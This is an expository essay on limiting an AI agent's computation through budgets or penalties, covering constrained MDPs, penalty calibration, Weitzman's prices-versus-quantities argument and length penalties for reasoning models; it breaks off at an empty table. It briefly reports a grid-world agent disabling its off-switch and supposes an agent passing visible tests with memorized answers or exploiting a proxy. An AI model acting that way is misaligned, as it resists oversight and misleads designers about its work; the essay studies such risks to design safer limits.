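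The two kinds of budget also differ in the search problem, where an average budget of 10 draws yields a plan worth 0.95 on average. With a cap of 10 draws in every run, the agent has no reason to stop early, so it makes all 10 and takes the best plan. The best of n draws is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the capped agent gets 10/11, or about 0.909. It would need a cap of 19 draws to average 0.95.

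The agent with the average budget does better because it can move draws from lucky runs to unlucky ones. It stops as soon as it finds a plan worth at least 0.9, which happens on the first draw in a tenth of all runs. In about 35% of runs, it needs more than 10 draws. The capped agent cannot move draws between runs, so in those 35% of runs it has to settle for a plan worth less than 0.9.

However, the cap makes extreme plans only slightly rarer. The agent with the average budget picks a plan from the top 1% in 10% of its runs, compared with 9.6% for the capped agent. Nearly all of the difference in average value comes from the capped agent's bad runs.

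An average budget makes sense if the aim is to save money. Liu and colleagues chose one for their language models because olympiad problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic, and a strict limit on each answer would stop the model from using more on hard problems. A per-run budget makes more sense if a single run could do serious damage.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies this difference in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to increase a reward. The agents have a limit on "cost", which counts safety violations, such as entering a hazard, and not computation, but the limit has the same form as a compute budget. In one example, an agent has zero cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in another 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, even though one run in ten has four times the permitted cost.

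They then trained agents with five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on average cost. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit across all runs, so these figures partly reflect the methods' failure to keep average cost within the limit. The clearest case is an agent trained with constrained policy optimization on the easiest task. Its average cost of 19 was within the limit, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139.

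### Holding every run to the limit

To stay within a per-run budget, an agent has to track what it has used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a simple game in which each move to the left brings one unit each of reward and damage, and a move to the right ends the damage. If the agent may take at most 5 units of damage in any run, it should move left five times and then right, so it has to count its moves.

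If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, the agent doesn't need to count. It moves left with probability 5/6 each time, which also gives an average reward of 5. But its damage varies widely. It takes no damage in one run out of six, and more than 10 units in about 13% of runs.

A constant penalty per unit of computation does not reproduce a cap. It penalizes the tenth and eleventh draws equally, whereas a cap of 10 draws allows the tenth without penalty and rules out the eleventh. To imitate a cap, the penalty per unit must depend on how much computation the agent has already used.

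Several methods in reinforcement learning work like this. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) lets the agent base its decisions on how much of the budget it has used so far, and reduces the reward once the agent exceeds the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter version by Sootla and colleagues, who make the penalty infinite once the agent exceeds the budget, so the best policy never exceeds it.

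In the search problem, a finite penalty is enough to reproduce the budget. An extra draw can add at most 0.5 to the expected value of the agent's plan, and it adds that much only when the best plan so far is worth 0. If the first 10 draws carry no penalty and each later one carries a penalty of more than 0.5, the agent will behave exactly as it would under a cap of 10. But the designer has to know how valuable the plans can be, because if they become 100 times as valuable, the penalty for an extra draw has to rise above 50.

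The designer could also penalize the computation that the agent reserves instead of the computation it uses. Suppose the agent must reserve its draws before it starts, with a penalty of 0.008 for each reserved draw, whether or not the agent uses it. The tenth draw adds about 0.0091 to the expected value of the agent's best plan, and the eleventh adds about 0.0076, so the agent reserves exactly 10. A constant penalty works here because it applies to the size of the agent's cap, and the curve n/(n + 1) is concave. It would not work for the repair agent, whose curve dips at 4 units whether or not the agent reserves its computation in advance.

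Training an agent to stay within a limit even in its worst runs may be hard. On hazardous navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including one that tracks the remaining budget. As they tightened each constraint, the agents' reward fell almost to zero before the worst runs came within the limit. On simulated running and hopping tasks, however, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

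Computation is easier to limit than collisions with hazards in one respect, because an engineer can stop a program when it reaches its limit, even if the program has not learned to stop by itself. But a program stopped before it finishes may have produced nothing useful.

### What duality guarantees

A general theorem covers average budgets for agents that make a series of decisions. Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A constrained MDP adds limits on the expected totals of other quantities, such as computation.

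*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bound from the dual problem is exact for constrained MDPs. In the repair example, the bound for a budget of 4 is tightest at a penalty of 0.1 per unit, where the highest net value is 0 and the bound is therefore 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The agent can achieve 0.4 under an average budget but only 0.3 under a per-run budget. The difference of 0.1 is called the duality gap.

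The theorem has four conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and Slater's condition must hold, meaning that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. The limits must apply to expected totals that weight later steps less than earlier ones. The agent must also be able to use any policy, including random ones.

The proof shows that the trade-off curve is concave. For the best policy under each of two different budgets, we can record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Paternain and colleagues use the fact that for any blend of these two records, some policy produces that blend. Total reward and total computation are both sums over the record, so this policy's reward and computation are the same blend of the original two policies' rewards and computation. A straight line between any two points on the curve therefore never rises above the curve.

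A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy. The gap can be larger when the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

The theorem establishes how much utility an agent can get within an average budget, but not that an agent with the right penalty will keep to that budget.

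### Options that tie

With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the repair agent gets a net value of 0 from doing nothing, from a full repair, and from any random mixture of the two. The best choice for an average budget of 4 is the mixture that makes a full repair 40% of the time. But an agent that always makes a full repair scores just as well under the penalty while using two and a half times the budget. Changing the penalty slightly does not help, as with the average budget of half a draw in the search problem.

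In a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári calls this problem "the scalarization fallacy", the belief that once we know the right multipliers, we can add the constraints to the reward and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. He assumes finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. Under these assumptions, an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in some constrained MDPs only randomized policies are optimal. A method that solves the penalized problem may therefore return a policy that is wrong for the constrained one.

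His example has two states, left and right, and in its simplest form only the agent's first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there for a reward of 0, or move right for a reward of 1. Moving right also takes 1 point off a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 in both reward and the second score. If 80% of runs start on the left, the best policy is to move right in a quarter of those runs, which brings the second score's average to exactly zero. The multiplier is 1, which makes an agent on the left indifferent between moving and staying.

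With an average limit, what an agent may do in one run depends on what happens in all the others. Here, the right fraction depends on where the other runs start. If every run started on the left, the agent should never move, because there would be no runs on the right that stayed under the limit to offset its moves.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. To replace the requirements with rewards, the designer would have to give time in each region a weight. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the place between the regions, the most it can. If one weight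 is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, the robot gets the same reward wherever it goes, so every policy is equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that at the correct multipliers, every best policy for the constrained problem is among the best policies for the penalized one. The robot example shows that the converse fails, because some best policies for the penalized problem are not best for the constrained one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that some problems in a broader class, which includes constrained MDPs, cannot be expressed by any reward that stays fixed over time and depends only on the current state and action.

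If the trade-off curve bends at the budget, every option that is best under the penalty uses exactly the budgeted amount, so ties cause no problem. This is the case in the search problem at an average of 10 draws. When the curve is straight at the budget, as it is for the repair agent, options that use less than the budget tie with options that use more.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continually adjusting the multiplier while the agent works, after training the agent to respond to any value of it. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then satisfy every requirement with probability 1, and that its average reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the size of the adjustments. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that what the agent observes between adjustments is an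 unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run average.

Suppose the repair agent's penalty per unit of computation starts at 0.099. After each task, the penalty rises by 0.001 for each unit the agent used above 4, or falls by 0.001 for each unit below. The agent makes a full repair, which raises the penalty to 0.105, then does nothing for two tasks, which lowers it to 0.097. After another full repair and another idle task, the penalty is back at 0.099 and the cycle repeats. The agent makes two full repairs in every five tasks, so it averages exactly 4 units per task, but it never settles on a single policy, and each full repair still takes 10 units.

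## Setting the size of the penalty or the budget

The repair agent's penalty stayed around 0.1 per unit because the designer had already decided that the agent should average 4 units per task. A designer has to choose either a target like this or the penalty itself. If the penalty is too weak, the agent maximizes almost as before, and if it is too strong, the agent does nothing useful. The severity of this calibration dilemma depends on how wide the range is between those two extremes.

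### How much room the designer has

In the search problem, a wide range of penalties is acceptable. The agent draws plans worth between 0 and 1, and with a penalty of c per draw it averages 1/√(2c) draws. A designer who would accept any average from 2 to 20 draws can set the penalty anywhere between 0.125 and 0.00125, a hundredfold range. The range is this wide because the average depends on the square root of the penalty, so a penalty that is four times too low only doubles the number of draws.

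Errors in the penalty have larger effects under some other distributions of plan values. Suppose every plan is worth at least 1, and the chance that a plan is worth more than x is 1/x³. Seven plans in eight are worth less than 2, but one in a thousand is worth more than 10. When the agent's best plan so far is worth u, the expected gain from another draw is 1/(2u²). With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the agent keeps drawing until it finds a plan worth at least 10, which takes 1,000 draws on average. If the designer sets the penalty four times too low, at 0.00125, the agent keeps drawing until it finds a plan worth at least 20, which takes 8,000 draws on average. So errors in the penalty matter most when rare plans score far better than the rest, which is also when a thorough search is most worrying.

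Room can also disappear because the penalty covers more than the search. An agent needs computation to carry out its plan as well as to find it, and a simple meter counts both. Return to plans worth between 0 and 1, and suppose that carrying one out takes as much computation as 100 draws. At a price of 0.005, this adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the agent still expects a net payoff of 0.4. If the designer raises the price to shorten the search, the whole task stops being worthwhile at a price of about 0.0087, when the agent is still averaging 7.6 draws. No price makes it average five. (This is the problem of late returns again, since the first 100 units achieve nothing by themselves.)

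### When the stakes or the agent's efficiency change

The designer may set a price that suits one task and then give the agent another. If plans are worth up to s instead of up to 1, the average number of draws is

√(s/2c)

A single penalty per draw is too high for small tasks and too low for large ones. With a penalty of 0.005, a task worth less than 0.01 gets no draws, because even the first would gain less than its penalty. A task worth 1 gets 10 draws, and one worth 100 gets 100. To get 10 draws on each task, the designer would have to set the penalty at 0.00005 for a task worth 0.01 and at 0.5 for a task worth 100.

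Researchers have met the same difficulty with impact penalties, which penalize an agent for changing the world rather than for computing. These penalties are meant to give a powerful AI a reason not to change the world drastically in pursuit of its goals (Naiff and Goel, *Low-impact agency*, 2023). In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli prove that if a designer multiplies every reward by some factor, the penalty rate in their method must be multiplied by the same factor to leave the agent's best behavior unchanged.

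Utility has no natural unit, so scoring a finished task as 100 instead of 1 cuts the effective penalty to a hundredth without changing the goal. One remedy is to set the penalty for each draw as a share of s, the value of the task. If the penalty is half a percent of s, the agent averages 10 draws on every task. But someone then has to estimate s, and the agent gives an important task no more thought than a trivial one.

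A fixed budget doesn't depend on the stakes either. With an average budget of 10 draws, the agent makes 10 draws whether the task is worth 0.01 or 100. It wastes computation on the small task, and on the large one it gives up a gain of 4.5 because its plan is worth 95 on average instead of 99.5.

A budget is instead sensitive to how much the agent can do with each unit of computation. Suppose a better algorithm lets the agent make each draw with a hundredth of the computation. A budget that used to allow 10 draws now allows 1,000. Under a penalty, the charge per draw falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, so the agent makes 100 draws and uses a tenth as much computation as before. The following table measures computation in units of what one draw required before the improvement.

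| Change | Average draws with a penalty of 0.005 per unit | Average draws with an average budget of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Task worth 100 times as much | 100 | 10 |
| Each draw takes a hundredth of the computation | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These results come from a toy model, and a budget can sometimes restrain the agent more than a penalty does. With the rare plans described earlier, an agent penalized 0.005 per unit averages 1,000 draws. After the same improvement in efficiency, it averages a million, because the penalty per draw is now low enough to make searching for very rare plans worthwhile. An agent with a fixed average budget of 1,000 units would make only 100,000 draws. So a penalty restrains an increasingly efficient agent better than a budget does only if returns to further search diminish quickly.

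### Utility without a ceiling

Plans in that example have no maximum value, but a computation penalty still stops the search because very good plans are rare enough. If the chance of a plan worth more than x were 1/x instead of 1/x³, the expected gain from another draw would always be infinite, and no finite penalty would stop the agent.

A fixed penalty per unit of computation can also fail to limit a less exotic agent. Suppose an agent gets 1 for every pink car and can put computation into better methods of painting, so that C units let it paint C²/1,000 cars. At a penalty of 10 per unit, using 1,000 units would paint 1,000 cars for a penalty of 10,000, which is not worthwhile. But 20,000 units would paint 400,000 cars for a penalty of 200,000, and still larger projects would be better. Raising the penalty to 100 per unit only means that projects must be 10 times as large to be worthwhile.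 A per-run budget of 1,000 units limits this agent to 1,000 cars, however much it values them.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) anticipate this problem for impact penalties. Their agent maximizes u − μR, where u is its utility from the task, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. R has no upper bound, but they give u one so that the agent will not accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. They choose a bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty.

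With a computation penalty, a ceiling on utility guarantees a limit on average computation. Suppose utility always lies between 0 and s, and doing nothing has a net value of 0. The agent will choose an option only if its utility is at least as large as its penalty, so λC cannot exceed s. Average computation is therefore at most

s/λ

The guarantee may be loose. In the search problem with a penalty of 0.005, it allows 200 draws on average, while the agent makes only 10. The ceiling must also cover everything the agent does. An agent that can earn up to 1 on each of a million tasks has a ceiling of a million, so it may accept a very large penalty for a plan that helps with all of them.

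### Why there may be no safe price

Suppose a useful plan takes 10 units of computation and scores 0.9, while a harmful plan takes 1,000 units and scores more. The agent will carry out the useful plan only if the price is below 0.09 per unit, since otherwise it would rather do nothing. But if the price is too low, the harmful plan's extra score is worth its extra computation. The range of safe prices depends on how well the harmful plan scores:

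| Score of the harmful plan | Prices at which the agent chooses the useful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 to 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| 100 | None |

In the last case, the agent does nothing when the penalty per unit of computation is above 0.1 and carries out the harmful plan when it is below 0.1. In general, a safe penalty exists only if the useful plan scores more per unit of computation than the harmful one. This is another reason to cap utility, because with a cap of 1, a harmful plan that takes 1,000 units can't score more than 0.001 per unit.

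A per-run budget is easier to set. Any budget from 10 units to just under 1,000 allows the useful plan and rules out the harmful one, whatever the harmful plan scores. But if the harmful plan takes only 5 units, every budget that allows the useful plan also allows the harmful one. A penalty would make matters worse, because it would favor the harmful plan for using less computation.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a different reason why a low-impact agent may have no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything, they may report and comment on it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. The agent might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Computation does not spread in this way, so a small amount can remain small.

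In *Conservative Agency*, no single penalty rate worked on two of the tasks for an agent that learned by trial and error. Turner and colleagues tested agents in simple grid worlds and penalized them for changing their ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the run, which incurred a penalty equal to the rate, λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never reached it. In another world, the agent was supposed to let people switch it off, but the agent that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1.

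A better measure of impact solved the problem. An agent that planned ahead compared the effects of its actions over several steps, which made the penalty for disabling the switch much larger. It passed all five tests with λ at 0.67. If a designer cannot find a penalty weight that works, the problem may likewise be what the penalty counts.

### Finding the price by trial and error

If a workable penalty exists, the designer can look for it by bisection. The designer finds one penalty that is too high and another that is too low, tries one between them, and repeats on whichever half of the range contains the target.

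Bisection relies on the agent using no more computation when the price goes up. For an agent that always makes the best choice, this is guaranteed. Let x₁ be its choice at a price of λ₁, and x₂ its choice at λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

U(x₁) − λ₁C(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) − λ₁C(x₂)

U(x₂) − λ₂C(x₂) ≥ U(x₁) − λ₂C(x₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves

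(λ₁ − λ₂) · [C(x₂) − C(x₁)] ≥ 0

So if λ₁ is the higher price, x₁ cannot use more computation than x₂.

In the search problem, suppose the designer wants an average of 10 draws and has already tried penalties of 0.125 and 0.00005 per draw, which gave averages of 2 and 100. Because these penalties are so far apart, the designer next tries their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.0025, which gives 14.1 draws. Four more steps of this kind give 5.3, 8.7, 11.1 and 9.8 draws, so the seventh penalty tried comes within 2% of the target. This assumes that the designer can measure each average accurately. Individual runs vary so much that reducing the standard error of the average to 0.2 draws takes about 2,250 runs.

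Ramirez and colleagues also needed seven trials in an experiment with a neural network, though each of theirs was a full training run. They wanted at least half of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to be zero. Their two starting penalties produced networks that kept 25% and 85% of their parameters. Five steps of bisection then produced a network that met the requirement to within one percentage point. They point out that a penalty that works for one network or task may fail on another, so a designer may have to repeat the search after changing either.

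A search can also easily miss the right penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. A penalty of 1 produced an average of 54%, and the next one up, about 2.15, overshot to at least 75%. They acknowledge that a finer search between these two values might find one that works.

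If the agent is unsafe, the trials themselves can be dangerous, because bisection starts with a penalty that is too low. In the search problem, this penalty let the agent make 10 times as many draws as the designer wanted. Bisection also cannot reach the target if the trade-off curve dips there, as it did for the repair agent's patch.

### Starting strict and relaxing

A more cautious procedure, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider, is to start with a penalty so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their grid worlds, where low penalties led to side effects. Stopping as soon as the agent becomes effective reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

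Armstrong and Levinstein do not consider this especially safe, because a designer could lower the penalty a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip over the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. In the earlier example with a harmful plan worth 50, the safe range runs from about 0.05 to 0.09. A designer who halves the penalty each time could go from 0.095 to 0.0475 and miss it. Cutting the penalty by 10% each time would avoid this, but the designer doesn't know in advance how narrow the safe range is, or whether there is one at all.

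Stopping at the first sign of activity can also leave the agent with the wrong plan. As the penalty per unit of computation falls, the agent first adopts the plan with the highest score per unit. Suppose it has a useful plan that scores 0.9 for 10 units and a trick that scores 0.5 for 2 units. It starts using the trick when the penalty falls below 0.25 per unit, and switches to the useful plan only when the penalty falls below 0.05. If the trick is a table of memorized answers that passes the visible tests, a designer may mistake it for useful work and stop lowering the penalty.

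A penalty that is safe in testing may also be too low after deployment. In the search problem, suppose the designer lowers the penalty per draw until the agent makes 10 draws on test tasks worth 1. If the agent then meets a task worth 100, it will make 100 draws at the same penalty. Starting with a high penalty does not protect against this unless the tests include tasks with stakes as high as those the agent will face.

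It can be more convenient to start with a small penalty and increase it during training. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied an impact penalty in SafeLife, a game in which an agent earns rewards by building or removing patterns of cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, so the researchers could measure side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. During training, they steadily raised λ, the weight on the penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. When they raised it to 0.5 instead, the agent became more cautious, and at the higher values they tried, up to 5, it stopped moving. The penalty does little to restrain the agent at first, and Turner and colleagues warn that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

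They also chose their settings on one task before using them on three others, which gives some idea of how well a penalty carries over. On the original task, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. On the other three, it caused about 75%, 63% and 39%. The researchers carried over many settings together, so the penalty rate may not be the main reason the results varied.

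### Letting the price adjust itself

A designer who knows the budget but not the matching price can let the agent's own use of computation set the price, as in the repair example. After each batch of runs, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η · (C − B)

where C is the average computation the agent used, B is the budget and η is a step size that the designer chooses. If the result is below zero, λ becomes zero.

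Suppose the search agent has an average budget of 10 draws and starts with a penalty of 0.02 per draw. It averages 5 draws, so the price falls. With a step size of 0.0005, it averages 9.6 draws after 10 adjustments, and further adjustments bring it closer to 10. A larger step size can prevent it from ever settling. With a step size of 0.003 and a starting price of 0.0045, the agent averages 10.5 draws in the first batch, then 9.0, 12.4, 6.9 and 20.4. Each correction overshoots by more than the last. (These figures leave out random variation within each batch.)

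The designer still has to choose a step size, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is easier than choosing a penalty, because a poor penalty changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size only makes the solution worse. In their classification experiment, they tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes that they had tried as penalties, and 15 of them brought the average probability to the 70% target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the right level before training ended. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target while meeting the requirement. Adjusting the multiplier made each training run about 5% slower in this experiment and less than 2% slower in the one with the neural network's parameters.

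Ramirez and colleagues note that designers usually start the multiplier at zero. This may be reasonable when exceeding the limit for a while does no harm. But the search agent with no penalty never stops drawing, so a designer who limits computation for safety should start with a high multiplier and let it fall. A multiplier that keeps rising often means that no available behavior satisfies the limit.

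The rule corrects for changes in the stakes only after the fact. If the search agent's tasks become worth 100 times as much, the agent makes 100 draws in the next batch, and the penalty per draw has to rise from 0.005 to 0.5 to bring it back to 10. With the step size of 0.0005 that worked well before, the rule takes about 300 adjustments to get the agent within 5% of the budget.

When the agent becomes more efficient, the adjustment rule makes it search more than a fixed penalty rate would. If each draw takes a hundredth of the computation it did before, an agent with a fixed rate uses only a tenth of its former computation. The adjustment rule responds to the unused computation by lowering the rate until the agent makes 1,000 draws and uses the whole budget again. A self-adjusting rate therefore has the same weakness as the budget it is based on. The designer can avoid this by setting a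 minimum rate, but choosing that minimum brings back some of the work of choosing a fixed rate.

### Whether to state a limit or a price

Ramirez and colleagues prefer to state a limit whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A limit of 10,000 tokens has a unit, and an outsider can check whether the agent kept to it. If the designer raises the limit to 20,000, anyone reading the specification can see that the requirement has changed. Under a penalty, the designer can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which may look like routine tuning. An outsider can still measure how many tokens the agent uses, but has no stated limit to compare that number with.

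An auditor can check whether an agent stayed within a token limit, such as 10,000 tokens, but this doesn't show whether the limit was a good one. To know that 10,000 tokens is safe, someone would have to know that finding a harmful plan takes more than that, and that the agent won't become efficient enough to find one with less.

A penalty lets the agent use more computation on the tasks where it adds the most utility. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which tasks are hard or important, as long as the utility function reflects their importance. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a quantity the designer merely wants to discourage, especially when no clear threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable amounts. Electricity cost fits this description well, because the 10,001st token costs no more than the 10,000th.

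But directing effort toward high stakes helps only if the agent's utility function measures those stakes correctly. If the function assigns far too much utility to a harmful outcome, a computation penalty leads the agent to search hardest for ways to bring it about, whereas under a budget the agent puts no more computation into that outcome than into any other.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Economists have a precise version of this choice. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a planner should order a producer to make a certain quantity of a good, or set a price for the good and let the producer choose the quantity. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, either method can achieve the best result. (Weitzman assumes the usual curvature, and notes that without it there may be no price that supports a given quantity.)

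The methods differ when the planner is unsure of the producer's costs. An order fixes the quantity even if production turns out to be very expensive. A price lets the producer make less when costs are high and more when they are low, but the planner no longer knows how much will be produced.

Weitzman calculates the expected advantage of setting a price over ordering a quantity. Let k be the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises with quantity, and b the rate at which the benefit of one more unit falls. Let σ² be the variance of the planner's error about the cost of one more unit. As long as the uncertainty is fairly small, the advantage is approximately

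σ² (k − b) / (2k²)

A price is better than a quantity if k is larger than b, and worse if k is smaller. More uncertainty increases the difference between the methods without changing which is better.

Weitzman was writing about planners and firms, so applying his formula to AI agents is an extrapolation. A footnote in his paper covers sharing out a scarce good such as gasoline, where the good's value to its users takes the place of the producers' costs. For an agent, the scarce good is computation. The agent knows how much its task would benefit from more computation, and the designer is unsure. So k becomes the rate at which the agent's returns from computation diminish, and b becomes the rate at which the cost or harm to the designer from each further unit rises.

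The search problem provides a numerical test of Weitzman's formula. Suppose the agent's tasks are equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5, and the designer cannot tell which is which. Each draw costs the designer 0.005 in electricity. With an average budget of 10 draws on every task, the plan's expected value minus the cost of electricity is 0.90. With a price of 0.005 per draw instead, the agent makes about 7 draws on tasks worth 0.5 and 12 on those worth 1.5, which raises the expected net value by 0.0034. At 10 draws, k is 0.001, and b is 0 because the cost per draw is constant. The standard deviation of the value of one more draw is 0.0025. The formula therefore predicts that the price has an advantage of about 0.0031, close to the exact figure of 0.0034.

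Suppose that extra search is also risky, so that around 10 draws, each further draw does 0.004 more harm than the one before. Then b is 0.004, four times k, and by the formula, the budget is better by about 0.009. The agent still divides its effort better under a penalty, but the harm from the longer searches outweighs that benefit.

Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the planner sets a price for flights, too few may turn up, which could be disastrous. Ordering the right number is better, even if some of the flights are needlessly expensive. The same reasoning favors a budget if harmful plans start to appear after a certain amount of search, because b is then very large around that point. It also favors a budget if the agent's returns hardly diminish, because k is then close to zero and a small error in the penalty leads to a large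 error in the amount of computation.

These two cases lead Weitzman to argue more generally that a price can do enormously worse than a quantity if b is very large or k is very small, but can do enormously better only in a narrow set of circumstances. A planner who is unsure of both rates may therefore prefer a quantity to avoid the worst mistakes.

A correlation between costs and benefits can strengthen the case for a budget. The formula assumes that the planner's uncertainty about costs is independent of any uncertainty about benefits. In another footnote, Weitzman shows that setting a quantity compares better with setting a price if high costs tend to go with high benefits, because a price then leads producers to cut back when the good is most needed. The equivalent for an agent is that further search does the most harm on the tasks where it raises the agent's score the most. A price would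 then encourage the agent to search longest on those tasks. A designer should expect this if the score is a proxy and the agent gains most by exploiting the proxy's flaws.

Weitzman argues that neither the right price nor the right quantity is inherently easier to name, since in principle both require the same information. Ramirez and colleagues find limits much easier to state than penalties because they start from a limit that somebody has already set, such as the memory of a phone. Weitzman's planner still has to work out how much of the good there should be. A designer who wants to know how much search is safe has the same problem as the planner, and stating the answer as a budget does not make it easier to find.

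The choice between a price and a quantity also depends on how many separate activities the planner controls. Weitzman finds that a price does relatively better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because it shifts production toward whichever can produce most cheaply. He also mentions the economist J. H. Dales's proposal to combine the two for pollution, in which the government fixes the total and lets firms trade rights to shares of it. A designer could similarly fix the total computation for an agent with many tasks and use an internal price to divide it among them. One task could still take most of the total, so if a single long search can do serious damage, each task needs its own cap as well.

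## Training language models under token budgets and length penalties

A language model has to learn during training how much computation to use, so the amount it uses depends on the training method as well as the objective. Alex Graves made an early attempt to teach networks this in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). His networks read a sequence one item at a time and could take a variable number of internal steps on each item. He added a penalty for these steps to the training loss. The results were sensitive to the size of the penalty, and Graves hoped that later methods would set it automatically.

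Researchers have since returned to the problem with language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. They count a model's computation in tokens. They train the models mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, and then measure how long the answers are and how many are correct. They do not measure whether a model has become a mild optimizer.

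### How LACONIC enforces an average budget

Liu and colleagues designed LACONIC to hold a model to an average budget of B tokens per answer. At each training step, the model writes several answers to every question in a batch. An answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It also incurs a cost

c = max{ (L − B)/B, 0 }

where L is its length in tokens. The cost is zero up to the budget and reaches 1 at twice the budget. The answer's score is

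r − λc

With a budget of 1,500 tokens and λ = 0.3, a correct answer scores 1 if it has 1,200 tokens and 0.7 if it has 3,000. A wrong answer scores 0 at 1,200 tokens and −0.3 at 3,000.

The model learns from these scores through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

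After each step, LACONIC adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η · (average length/B − 1)

This is the self-adjusting rule described earlier, with the excess measured as a fraction of the budget. If a batch averages 3,000 tokens and the budget is 1,500, the bracketed term equals 1. With a step size of 0.002, one of the values Liu and colleagues tried, λ rises by 0.002 per batch and takes 150 such batches to go from 0 to 0.3. If λ falls to zero, the model trains on correctness alone.

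Short answers lower the average length, so they can offset long ones when the rule adjusts λ. But any answer over the budget is still penalized, even if the average is within the budget, so LACONIC does not solve the average-budget problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the resulting loss in expected reward is at most B/Lmax, where Lmax is the maximum length of an answer. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and the 4,000-token maximum they used in training, this bound would allow accuracy to be as much as 37.5 percentage points below the best possible. They describe the bound as conservative.

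Their proof that the multiplier converges assumes that average length changes continuously with λ. The repair agent from the earlier example violates this assumption, because its computation jumps from 10 units to 0 as the penalty passes 0.1 per unit.

The multiplier also has a ceiling. Without one, a long series of batches over the budget could raise λ so far that a correct answer was worth less than a wrong one. Take a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000. The longest correct answer exceeds the budget by 2,500 tokens, so its cost is 5/3 and its score is

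1 − (5/3)λ

This reaches zero when λ is 0.6. A wrong answer within the budget also scores zero, so above 0.6 a short wrong answer outscores the longest correct one. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a ceiling of

B/(Lmax − B)

which is 0.6 in this case and 0.33 for a budget of 1,000. The ceiling gives correctness priority over the budget. If λ reaches it and the answers are still too long, the penalty cannot rise any further and the model may stay over its budget.

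### What LACONIC did to length and accuracy

Liu and colleagues applied LACONIC to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model's average answer length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. Its pass@1, the share of questions it answers correctly on the first try, fell only from 51.06% to 50.28%.

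The budget accounts for only part of the reduction in answer length. Ordinary GRPO training, with no length cost but the same 4,000-token maximum, reduced the average length to 3,484 tokens and pass@1 to 48.40%. More than half of the reduction in length may therefore come from the maximum or from the extra training.

The average of 2,462 tokens is also well above the budget of 2,000. The model exceeded every budget that Liu and colleagues tried:

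| Budget in training | Average length in evaluation | Excess | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
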